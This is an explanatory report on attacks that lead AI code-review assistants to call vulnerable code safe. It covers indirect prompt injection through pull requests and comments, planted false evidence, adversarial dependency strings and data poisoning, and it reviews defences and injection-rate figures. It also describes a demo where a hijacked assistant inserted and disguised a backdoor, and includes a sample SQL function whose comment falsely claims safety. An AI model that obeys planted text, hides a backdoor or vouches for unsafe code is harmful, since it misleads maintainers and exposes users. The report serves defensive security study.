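# Attacks that make AI coding assistants say false things about code

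## What coding assistants read and what they tell their users

A coding assistant is a language-model system that writes, explains, repairs or reviews code. Well-known examples are GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The simplest assistants complete a line of code or answer a question in a chat window. Others use tools to search a project's files, run commands and post comments. Assistants also make statements about code. When a developer asks whether a function is safe or what a change will do, the assistant answers confidently.

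What a coding assistant says about code depends on what it has read, and strangers can write much of that material. Many public software projects accept bug reports and proposed changes from almost anyone, and models learn from code that anyone can publish. An attacker with no access to the assistant itself can therefore write something that makes it say false things about code, most often that vulnerable code is safe.

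### Instructions and material arrive together

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Whoever runs the assistant supplies a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its role and limits. The user supplies a request. The software around the model then adds material to work on, such as source files, error messages or the text of a bug report. According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot's cloud agent, the software combines the user's task with other contextual information into a prompt and sends it to the model.

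Model developers use labels to separate the system prompt from the user's turn, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But a label is just more text in the same sequence, and the weight a model gives it is learned in training. Nothing enforces that weight the way an operating system enforces file permissions. There may also be no labels within a single part, so if a user pastes in a file, a stranger's comment in that file arrives as part of the user's message. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same problem with attachments, which the model processes as a prompt that comes before the user's own.

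Unit 42 compares the weakness to SQL injection, an old fault in web software. Programs use SQL to query databases. A website with this fault pastes a visitor's search term straight into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL can change what the command does. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which treats the search term as data whatever it contains. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) gives this fix as a typical suggestion from an AI reviewer. Language models have no built-in equivalent of parameterised queries.

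Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that exploit this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the assistant, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that someone else's assistant will read, such as a file that a developer later asks it to explain. Text that contains no instructions can also mislead an assistant by making false claims that are relevant to its judgement.

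In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data, for example by publishing many code samples that describe an unsafe function as safe. The model may then repeat that description months later, even if its input contains no text from the attacker.

### One pull request through an automated review

Much of this report concerns pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. It consists of a diff, which shows the lines the author wants to add or remove, and a written description. Each saved step in the change, called a commit, also has a short message. Somebody normally reviews a pull request before a maintainer merges it into the project. A review agent is a coding assistant that reviews pull requests and recommends accepting or rejecting them.

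*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration of one such agent, from the open-source project strapi. When a contributor opens a pull request or marks it ready for review, a temporary machine starts, copies the repository and launches Claude Code with a prompt from the project's developers. The developers ask for a comprehensive review of code quality and security, and tell the agent to look for vulnerabilities, check how the code cleans its input and review the authentication logic. The agent reads the diff and the pull request's title, description and commit messages. Agents of this kind can also search the project's other files, inspect its history and look things up on the web. They post their findings as comments on the pull request.

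Copilot's reviewer works in much the same way. According to GitHub, it reads a pull request's diffs and metadata, gathers context from the entire repository, and skips some files, including dependency lists and logs. It also reads linked bug reports and other linked pull requests, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Project owners can add files of guidance for the reviewer, which Copilot takes from the branch with the proposed change, not the branch it will be merged into. GitHub presents this as a convenience, since developers can try out new guidance before merging it. It also matters for security, because one pull request can carry both a change and the instructions for reviewing it.

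The agent reads text written by several people. The maintainers wrote the prompt and approved the existing code. The contributor wrote the diff, any comments inside it, the description and the commit messages. A linked bug report may come from a third person whom nobody on the project knows. In its guide to reviewing agent-written changes, GitHub warns against putting pull request text, bug report text or commit messages into a prompt unchecked, as reported in @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026).

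By default, Copilot's code reviews are "Comment" reviews, which do not count towards the approvals a project requires, though an owner can configure Copilot to approve changes. GitHub reports that Copilot gives feedback in 71% of reviews and none in the other 29%. A busy maintainer can easily take the lack of feedback to mean that the code has no problems.

The newest version of GitHub Copilot uses several AI reviewers for each code change. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes three tiers. The cheapest runs four reviewers and publishes a finding when enough of them agree. The middle tier runs three, and the most thorough runs eight across three models. In both of these tiers, another AI reviewer checks the findings and may look outside the diff. In GitHub's example, one reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product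 was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled the case, so Copilot had grounds to drop the warning. Checking other files is sensible, but it makes the final verdict depend on more of the repository than the lines under review.

### The statements users rely on

Developers take several kinds of statement from an assistant, and some are much easier to check than others.

| What the assistant states | Example | How a user could check |
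|---|---|---|
| The code is safe | "User input cannot reach this query" | Expert review or scanning software; neither proves that no fault remains |
| The code is correct | "The loop covers every record" | Tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of |
| What the code does | "This function only reads the log" | Reading the code closely, or running it in isolation |
| Where the code came from | "This matches the official library" | Comparison with the original |
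| A package or function exists | "Install this package to parse dates" | The package registry or the compiler; neither vouches for the publisher |
| Tests or scans ran | "All tests pass" | The log of the run |

The case in the last row has become more common as agents take on whole tasks. Copilot's coding agent scans its own code with CodeQL, a static analyser (a conventional program that searches code for known faults without running it). It tries to fix what the scan finds and then, as Help Net Security reports, describes what it did in the pull request summary. Anyone reading the summary relies on the agent's description of the checks as well as on the checks themselves.

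False statements near the bottom of the table tend to be found quickly. A call to a function that does not exist, for example, usually fails in a project's automatic tests. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, the dangerous error is code that compiles, passes every test and is still wrong, for instance because it omits a permission check on a path that the tests never exercise. A false claim that code is safe is similarly hard to catch, because the program keeps working for ordinary users and the fault shows only when someone exploits it.

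### Naming vulnerabilities and counting errors

The terms for security faults come from two public catalogues. A CVE is the record of one vulnerability in one product. For example, CVE-2024-3094 records the backdoor that a trusted maintainer hid in the compression software XZ Utils while appearing to do routine maintenance. A CWE is a class of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89). Researchers often build their tests from CVEs because the repair gives them vulnerable and fixed versions of the same file.

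Researchers can use such pairs to calculate two rates. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of vulnerable samples that a model flags as vulnerable. The false positive rate is the share of samples labelled safe that the model also flags. Both are needed, because a model that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every vulnerability but be of little use. When Alexopoulos and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, about 247 vulnerable files in neutral terms, it flagged 240 of them, a detection rate of 97.2%. It also flagged 96.8% of the 250 fixed files. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, had an only somewhat better false positive rate of 88%. Some fixed files may have been flagged for real faults other than the one that was repaired, so the label "safe" is approximate.

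Product evaluations often report precision instead of the false positive rate. Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes GitHub's test set of 219 pull requests, where precision is the share of an agent's findings that match known issues. If an agent makes ten findings and eight match, its precision is 80%, no matter how many issues it missed.

AI reviewers miss many issues even when there is no attacker. GitHub estimated that its three tiers caught 57%, 61% and 67% of issues in its own tests, which covered general bugs as well as security faults. A mistaken all-clear therefore does not prove that an attack took place. To prove that an attacker caused a false statement, a researcher must show that the assistant would not have made it without the attacker's text.

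### How much review is automated, and why errors matter

Automated code review became common in about two years. PullFlow, a company that makes code-review software, analysed 40.3 million public pull requests. Mandhro's *GitHub Copilot just crushed every AI review startup (40.3M PR analysis)* reports that AI reviewers took part in 1.1% of them in February 2024 and 14.9% in November 2025. The analysis left out quiet repositories, so the share across all of GitHub may well have been lower. GitHub said that in the first half of 2026 Copilot alone accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its platform, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. This figure isn't directly comparable with PullFlow's, because it counts reviews rather than pull requests. Growth has continued. Use of AI-assisted review rose by more than 90% over the year to September 2026, according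 to GitHub's annual report, as summarised in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. Microsoft's internal reviewer handles more than 600,000 pull requests a month, nearly 90% of the company's total, according to Winaero's *Microsoft expands use of AI in code reviews*.

Meanwhile, there is far more code to review. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests from mid-2025 by who handled them, and found that the reviewer was usually a single developer working alone, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). If that developer relies on the assistant's summary or verdict,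 no one else may catch a false statement before the code goes into the project and reaches everyone who installs it.

Experiments with users can test whether people rely on assistants in this way. In an early one, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants five security-related programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. They randomly gave 33 of them access to an assistant that ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The assisted group gave insecure answers more often on all but one of the tasks. On the SQL task, about 36% of the assisted answers were insecure, against 7% of the others, although 7% of a group of 14 is one person. Yet the participants with the assistant were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

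The study used a much weaker model than current ones, and 85% of the participants were students. It also involved no attacker, and it measured people's confidence in code they had written with help, not their readiness to accept an assistant's verdict on a stranger's code. It does show that access to an assistant can raise people's confidence while the security of their code falls. Perry and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into rephrasing their requests produced code with fewer vulnerabilities. Their caution may have helped, or better programmers may have been more cautious.

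## When a false statement about code counts as an induced one

An assistant's false statement about code counts as an induced false claim if the assistant read text that an attacker supplied and would not have made the statement without that text.

Take a short Python function that looks up a customer by name:

```python
# Parameterised query: user input is never part of the SQL.
def find_customer(db, name):
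    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The comment is false. The function joins the name directly into the database command, which leaves it open to SQL injection. A parameterised version would put a placeholder in the command and pass the name separately. Python ignores comments, so deleting this one would not change the function's behaviour.

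Suppose a contributor wrote the comment to get the function through review, and a developer asks an assistant whether the function is open to SQL injection. The reply is easier to classify if we know what the assistant would have answered with the comment deleted.

| Reply with the comment | Reply without it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe. The query is parameterised." | "Vulnerable. The name goes straight into the SQL." | Induced false claim |
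| "Safe. The function checks the name first." | "Vulnerable. The name goes straight into the SQL." | Induced false claim, though the comment mentions no such check |
| "Safe. The query is parameterised." | The same | Unprompted error |
| "Vulnerable. The comment is wrong." | "Vulnerable. The name goes straight into the SQL." | True statement; the attack failed |
| "The comment describes the query as parameterised." | "Vulnerable. The name goes straight into the SQL." | True statement about the comment, but a misleading answer |

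The reply in the last row falls outside the definition because it contains no false statement about the code, though a developer could easily take it as an all-clear. Philosophers call a true statement that misleads a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before.

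The definition also excludes honest mistakes in comments. Perhaps the query was once parameterised, and a colleague rewrote it without updating the comment. The assistant's reply would be just as false and harmful, but there would be no attacker. An assistant that sees only the file can't tell the two cases apart, but researchers can because they plant the text themselves.

### The verdict function

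In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerability detector as a function f(C, S), where S is the code and C is the context, meaning the request and any other information that comes with the code. The function returns 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe". They kept S the same, changed only C, for example by naming a different author, and compared the verdicts with those in a neutral context, C₀, containing only a plain request for a review.

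Let C₁ be the neutral context plus the attacker's text, and let t(S) be the truth about the code, again with 1 for vulnerable. An attacker has induced a false all-clear when

t(S) = 1, f(C₀, S) = 1 and f(C₁, S) = 0.

In the customer example, S is the part of the file that Python executes. The comment is part of the context, even though it is in the same file.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. We therefore have to compare how likely a false verdict is with and without the comment. If an assistant wrongly calls the function safe in 5% of runs without the comment and 60% with it, the comment causes roughly 55 of every 60 false verdicts in the runs that include it, assuming it never prevents one. We can't tell for certain whether it caused any particular one.

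Shahriar and colleagues call a model susceptible if it flags a different share of samples in a reassuring context than in an alarming one. A model could meet this definition without being induced to clear vulnerable code, because it might flag more code after an alarming remark and be unaffected by reassuring ones. Showing that reassurance induced a false all-clear requires a comparison with the neutral baseline.

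They also acknowledge that a change of verdict does not by itself prove bias, because context can be informative. An earlier warning about a piece of code, for example, is a good reason to look at it more closely. But a claim can be induced even when the assistant is not biased. If an attacker forges a clean scan report and the assistant believes it, the assistant may be reasoning sensibly from what it has read, but its all-clear is still false and was caused by the forged report.

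Data poisoning needs a different comparison because the attacker's text is in the training data and changes the model, not its input. The baseline is a second model, trained without the poisoned samples and given the same context and code. Retraining is feasible for small experimental models but rarely for large commercial ones.

### Errors, insecure code and agreement with the user

Assistants make many false statements about code without an attacker. In one of the neutral tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 reported an integer overflow in the image software ImageMagick, meaning that a multiplication could produce a number too large for its type. The code converted one of the two numbers to a 64-bit type before multiplying, but the model assumed that the conversion came afterwards. Even when a model correctly flagged a vulnerable file in these tests, its stated reason was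 wrong in 46% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

Writing insecure code is a separate problem from making false statements about code. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier attacks that use poisoned training data or specially optimised strings to make models produce vulnerable code. If a developer asks for a customer lookup and gets the string-joining function, the assistant has written faulty code but has made no statement about it. It makes a false statement if it describes the query as parameterised in a comment or in the pull request summary. A static analyser might catch the faulty code either way, but a developer who believes the description has less reason to run one.

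Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated beliefs at the expense of accuracy. Shahriar and colleagues left it out of their study because users do not typically state a belief in an automated review. Users often do state beliefs in a chat. A developer might write, "I've parameterised this query, so it's safe, right?" and the assistant might agree even though the query is unsafe. The assistant's statement is then false, but the mistake is the user's own and no attacker is involved.

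In a mixed case, the developer believes the query is parameterised because of the attacker's comment. If the assistant sees only the developer's question and the function without the comment, the attacker has deceived the developer, and the assistant has merely agreed with the developer. If the prompt also includes the comment, either the comment or the question could have caused the false statement, and a researcher would have to remove each in turn to find out which did.

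### Whether a false statement can be a lie

An induced false claim must be false, and it doesn't matter what the assistant believes. A lie, on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a statement made to another person that the speaker believes to be false and intends the other person to believe. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else, and by chance the comrade is there.

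Researchers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it does, because models seem to know things, such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a more practical definition. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer and check whether it contradicts that belief. Among the ten models whose results they list, all now old, the share of such contradictions ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

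Evidence from inside one model also suggests that deliberate falsehood depends on parts of the model that ordinary error does not. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions falsely. They then disabled 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and false answers fell to about the rate of the model's ordinary mistakes. But the intention to deceive came from the researchers' prompt, and it is unclear whether the model had one of its own.

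Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the word "lie". They argue that a liar has to care what the truth is, while these programs are designed to produce text that looks truthful whether or not it is. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. This fairly describes how developers first train a model to predict text, but it doesn't settle whether something like belief emerges from the training. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state counts as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and whether the model uses it.

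Even if models can lie, many induced false claims would not be lies. The test that Ren and colleagues use closely resembles the verdict function, since both compare a neutral answer with an answer under some influence. But they deliberately exclude prompts that present supposed new evidence, because such prompts may change what the model believes. The comment above the customer function presents such evidence. An assistant that accepts the comment has been misinformed and is repeating what it now believes. It would be closer to lying if the attacker's text ordered it to report the function as safe, and it obeyed after noting in its reasoning that the name goes straight into the SQL.

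Researchers can't yet reliably tell these cases apart. *Did you lie?* (Cooney and Africa, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs had been verified from their written reasoning. Detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). This was partly because the verification favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. The paper concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A definition of induced claims that included belief would therefore be very hard to apply.

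The attacker fits the description of a liar much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can lie to other people through something that is not a person, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A contributor who writes a false comment so that an assistant will pass it on to the maintainer does much the same.

### Wrong reasons, approvals and silence

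An assistant can reach the right verdict about code and still make a false statement in support of it. Shahriar and colleagues gave GPT 5.2 some code that crashes if its input contains duplicate attribute names. The model called the code safe in the neutral context. When the prompt attributed the code to an eminent security engineer, the model correctly called it vulnerable, but the fault it reported was a possible dangling pointer (a reference to memory that the program has already released). That claim was false and did not appear in the neutral answer, so it would count as an induced false claim if an attacker had supplied the attribution.

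The definition therefore has to apply separately to each statement in a reply, including the verdict. If an assistant correctly calls the customer function vulnerable but falsely explains that it writes names to a public log, a developer may look for the log and leave the injection vulnerability in place.

A bare approval is harder to classify because it contains no sentence that could be false. According to the encyclopedia, a nod can be a statement where convention gives it a meaning, and so can silence if people have agreed on what it signals. A Californian court convicted a prospective juror of perjury for failing to raise his hand in response to questions. By the same reasoning, if a project's rules define approval as "no security fault found", approving the customer function is a false statement. Where approval has no agreed meaning, it is only a recommendation. Alexopoulos and colleagues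 counted a review as an approval if it raised at most minor concerns and recommended merging. This is a sensible measure of whether an attack got through review, but some of those approvals may contain no false statement about the code.

Similarly, an omission counts only if it makes the answer false. Suppose a developer asks what the customer function does, and the assistant answers that it looks up customers by name. That answer is true even if the attacker's comment caused the assistant to leave out a warning. Some writers count deliberate withholding as lying, but the traditional definition does not, and Ren and colleagues leave omissions out of their benchmark. If the developer instead asks for a list of every injection risk and the assistant returns an empty list, the empty list is a false answer. Omissions that an attacker causes can be just as dangerous as false claims, so an experiment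 should count them, but separately.

Other statements are true of one version of the code and false of another. Suppose the main branch has a parameterised query and a pull request replaces it with the string-joining version. "The query is parameterised" is true of the main branch and false of the pull request, so whoever classifies the statement must first settle which version it is about. Broad claims also depend on the surrounding code. If every caller of the function picks the name from a fixed list, "user input cannot reach this query" may be true today and become false when somebody adds a search box. The narrower claim that the query is parameterised is false of the string-joining function whatever its callers do.

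Finally, an attacker can induce a false alarm. Suppose the function uses a placeholder, but a stranger's bug report claims that it joins strings. If the assistant called the function safe before the report and calls it vulnerable after, all three conditions hold, with t(S) = 0, f(C₀, S) = 0 and f(C₁, S) = 1. An attacker might do this to delay a real repair or to waste a maintainer's time. The truth condition needs care here because a "safe" label is only approximate. When Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 alerts on repaired files by hand, a quarter of them pointed to real faults.

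## Planted instructions and planted evidence

An attacker can make an assistant call vulnerable code safe by instructing it to or by giving it a false reason to. A planted instruction is untrusted text containing an order about what the assistant should do or say. Text is untrusted if someone other than the assistant's user or operator could have written it. Planted evidence is a false claim that is relevant to the assistant's judgement but contains no order.

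In the customer lookup, a comment telling AI reviewers to report the function as safe would be a planted instruction. The comment that calls the query parameterised is planted evidence. An assistant falls for the instruction by obeying the wrong person, but it can believe the false evidence while doing exactly what its user asked. Planted evidence also looks like ordinary, useful text, because most contributors who describe a query as parameterised are right.

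Planted instructions can make a coding assistant say false things as well as take harmful actions. In a demonstration by Unit 42, instructions hidden in a collection of social media posts made an assistant add a backdoor to an analysis script and disguise it as a step that fetched more data. A developer who believed that description would have had little reason to look closer.

Some planted instructions don't look like instructions. *TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a search algorithm to find strings of about 12 tokens that steered code completion when they appeared in a project's dependencies. The strings did nothing when the program ran. They produced the attacker's chosen code in up to 97.9% of attempts on small open models, and in over 90% on two commercial tools of the time. They count as planted instructions because they direct the model's output without supplying a reason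 for that output.

A single text can also contain both an instruction and evidence. For example, a comment might contain a claim that another system checks all input, followed by an instruction for reviewers to skip the function. An assistant that ignores the instruction may still accept the claim.

### How models learn to ignore planted instructions

Most protections against prompt injection deal with planted instructions. Three methods from 2024 show how they work.

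Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then material from tools, such as web pages and files. In some training examples, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, as when a user asks a car salesman chatbot to speak Spanish, and the model learned to comply. In others, the two conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The researchers treated every instruction found during browsing or tool use as conflicting.

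They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a version that had similar training without these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system prompt without this training worked much less well. The trained model was somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

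Later researchers have refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses five levels instead of three. Any such ranking depends on text being labeled correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once the surrounding software puts text under a privileged label, the model's training gives that text more influence. If a stranger's text arrives inside the user's message, the model may therefore treat it as having the user's authority.

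*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs no training. Spotlighting changes how untrusted text looks and adds an instruction in the system prompt never to obey text altered this way. The simplest version puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which strong models can read.

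Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an order to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Putting symbols at the start and end of each document only halved the rate, and an attacker who learned the symbols could copy them. They say datamarking may not suit code, and weaker models make mistakes with encoded text.

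It is also unclear how much of this success came from the model recognising who wrote the text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests of markers inserted into emails every eight characters. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to react to it. The model could still summarise the emails about as well as before, so most of their meaning survived.

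Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, returned to training, but showed the model bad answers as well as good ones. Each example contains a request, some data with an unrelated instruction added to it, and two answers. In one, the request is for a Python function that tests for prime numbers, and the added instruction is a question about dinosaurs. The good answer is the function, and the bad answer is about dinosaurs. Training then minimises this quantity:

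−log σ( β log [π(g | x) / π₀(g | x)] − β log [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)] )

Here x is the input, g is the good answer and b is the bad one. π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The quantity falls as the good answer becomes more likely, and the bad answer less likely, than under the original model.

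Before this training, the strongest attacks that Chen and colleagues tried succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Afterwards they succeeded 1% and 8% of the time. A computer had optimised these attacks against each model, though the training had included only much simpler ones.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign made larger models worse at working as agents. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, a Llama-3.3-70B model trained this way completed 15.5% of tasks, against 59.8% for the undefended model. A version trained with varied placement completed 84.5%, and attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time, against 14.7% for the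 undefended model.

### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and a few of these figures cover coding alone. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat's account of the model's February 2026 card. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rate of 0.41% on coding tasks, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The June tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario and used an adaptive attacker, who sees how the system responds and revises the attack. They may have been harder than the February test, so the rates don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6.

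The same model can be far more vulnerable in another setting. When Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

The security company Gray Swan has results for more models. It measures the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version of this test with 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or use other tools. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for two Claude models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report newer figures from Gray Swan's public tracker.

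| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | UA.News |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | UA.News |

The tests may not all have used the same attacks, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones matter when choosing a model for a review agent. UA.News reports that open models generally did worse than closed ones.

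OpenAI's internal results look better than its Gray Swan result. In the internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the model that generates these attacks. The company built it because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the usual tests. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the outside Gray Swan test is probably a better guide to how they handle unfamiliar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages count successful attempts in a test environment and are not the probability of a real breach.

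The Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card are meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as steal data, destroy it or send money without permission. A model might less reliably resist an instruction to describe a function as safe, because the requested output is only a few words and doesn't look dangerous. These rates don't measure how well models resist that kind of instruction.

### Why planted evidence gets past these protections

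Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would still be open to planted evidence. The argument has four premises.

1. **A reviewer must read the author's explanation to judge a change.** Suppose a pull request deletes a permission check from a payments page. The diff shows the deletion but not the reason for it. The author may have made a mistake, or the project may have moved the check to a gateway, a separate system that every request passes through first.
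2. **A reviewer cannot check some explanations from the code.** The gateway may run on another company's servers, with settings that nobody keeps in the repository.
3. **An explanation helps only if it can change the verdict.** A reviewer who hears about the gateway should be more willing to approve the deletion. If nothing the author wrote could make a difference, there would be no point in reading it.
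4. **An attacker can write what an honest contributor would write.** The attacker can submit the same deletion with the same description to a project whose gateway checks nothing.

If the two pull requests and everything else the reviewer can see are identical, then C and S are the same in both cases and so is the verdict f(C, S), even though the change is safe in one project and vulnerable in the other. A reviewer that approves the honest change because of its description will also approve the attacker's.

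Instruction ranking doesn't help here, because a statement about a gateway doesn't conflict with anyone's instructions. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a search for a basketball score. One search result contains an order to email the user's conversation to an attacker, and another gives the score. The ideal model ignores the order and reports the score. If the attacker had posted a false score instead, the model would have had no order to ignore.

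Spotlighting can show the model that an outsider wrote the description, but honest contributors are often outsiders too. It is also meant to preserve the text's meaning, so encoding a false description in base64 does not correct it.

SecAlign trains a model to answer the user's request using the data, which includes the description. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model responds to an injected instruction instead of processing it as data. By that standard, a model has resisted attack even if it processes the gateway claim as data and treats it as true. In *Meta-SecAlign*, the training targets are the undefended model's answers when the data doesn't contain the added instruction. If a false comment in the data misled that model, its false answer would become a training target.

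The argument doesn't establish how often planted evidence works. A strong model might find a particular explanation implausible. Experiments with false comments test how models react to one common form of planted evidence.

### How an attacker can exploit a useful signal

The attack can fool even a reviewer that reasons correctly. As an invented example, suppose a project receives 1,000 changes, 200 of them vulnerable, and the reviewer can't tell from the code which ones they are. Some change descriptions include the note "security reviewed". In the past, this note has appeared on 40% of safe changes and 10% of vulnerable ones, because contributors who arrange a security review tend to fix what it finds.

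Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a change with the note is vulnerable:

P(vulnerable | note) = P(note | vulnerable) × P(vulnerable) / P(note)

= (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.34 ≈ 6%

Seeing the note should therefore lower the reviewer's estimate from 20% to about 6%. Now suppose attackers write all the vulnerable changes and always add the note.

| | Safe changes with the note | Vulnerable changes with the note | Chance that a change with the note is vulnerable |
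|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 320 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 20 / 340 ≈ 6% |
| During the attack | 320 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 200 / 520 ≈ 38% |

The note now means that a change is more likely than average to be vulnerable. A reviewer that reasons as before but relies on one outdated number will put the chance at 6%. If it approves anything below 10%, it will let through all 200 vulnerable changes instead of 20.

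Attackers can make the note useless even if they write only a third of the vulnerable changes, as long as they always add it. The note carries no information once it is as common on vulnerable changes as on safe ones, where it appears 40% of the time. If attackers write a fraction *a* of the vulnerable changes and the rest still carry the note 10% of the time, it appears on *a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) of vulnerable changes, which is 40% when *a* is one third.

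A reviewer that noticed this could start treating the note as a warning, but it would then hold up the 320 safe changes that carry the note, and attackers could stop writing it. As long as the note takes no effort to add, attackers can adjust faster than a reviewer can gather statistics on them.

### Ignoring explanations or checking all of them

One response is to reject the third premise and give unverified explanations no weight. This stops planted evidence from producing a false all-clear, and it may be a sensible rule for a project's most sensitive files, but it also causes more false alarms on honest work. In the example, ignoring the note leaves the estimated risk of every change at 20%. A reviewer with a 10% limit would then flag all 1,000 changes, including the 320 safe ones that the note would have cleared before the attack. Experiments on defences can measure how many more false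 alarms real reviewers raise under this rule.

Under a more selective rule, the reviewer could ignore reassurances and heed only warnings, but then a stranger could delay a genuine repair by claiming that it introduces a fault. The reviewer could instead believe only maintainers. That would make attacks harder but wouldn't rule them out, since the XZ Utils backdoor came from a trusted maintainer.

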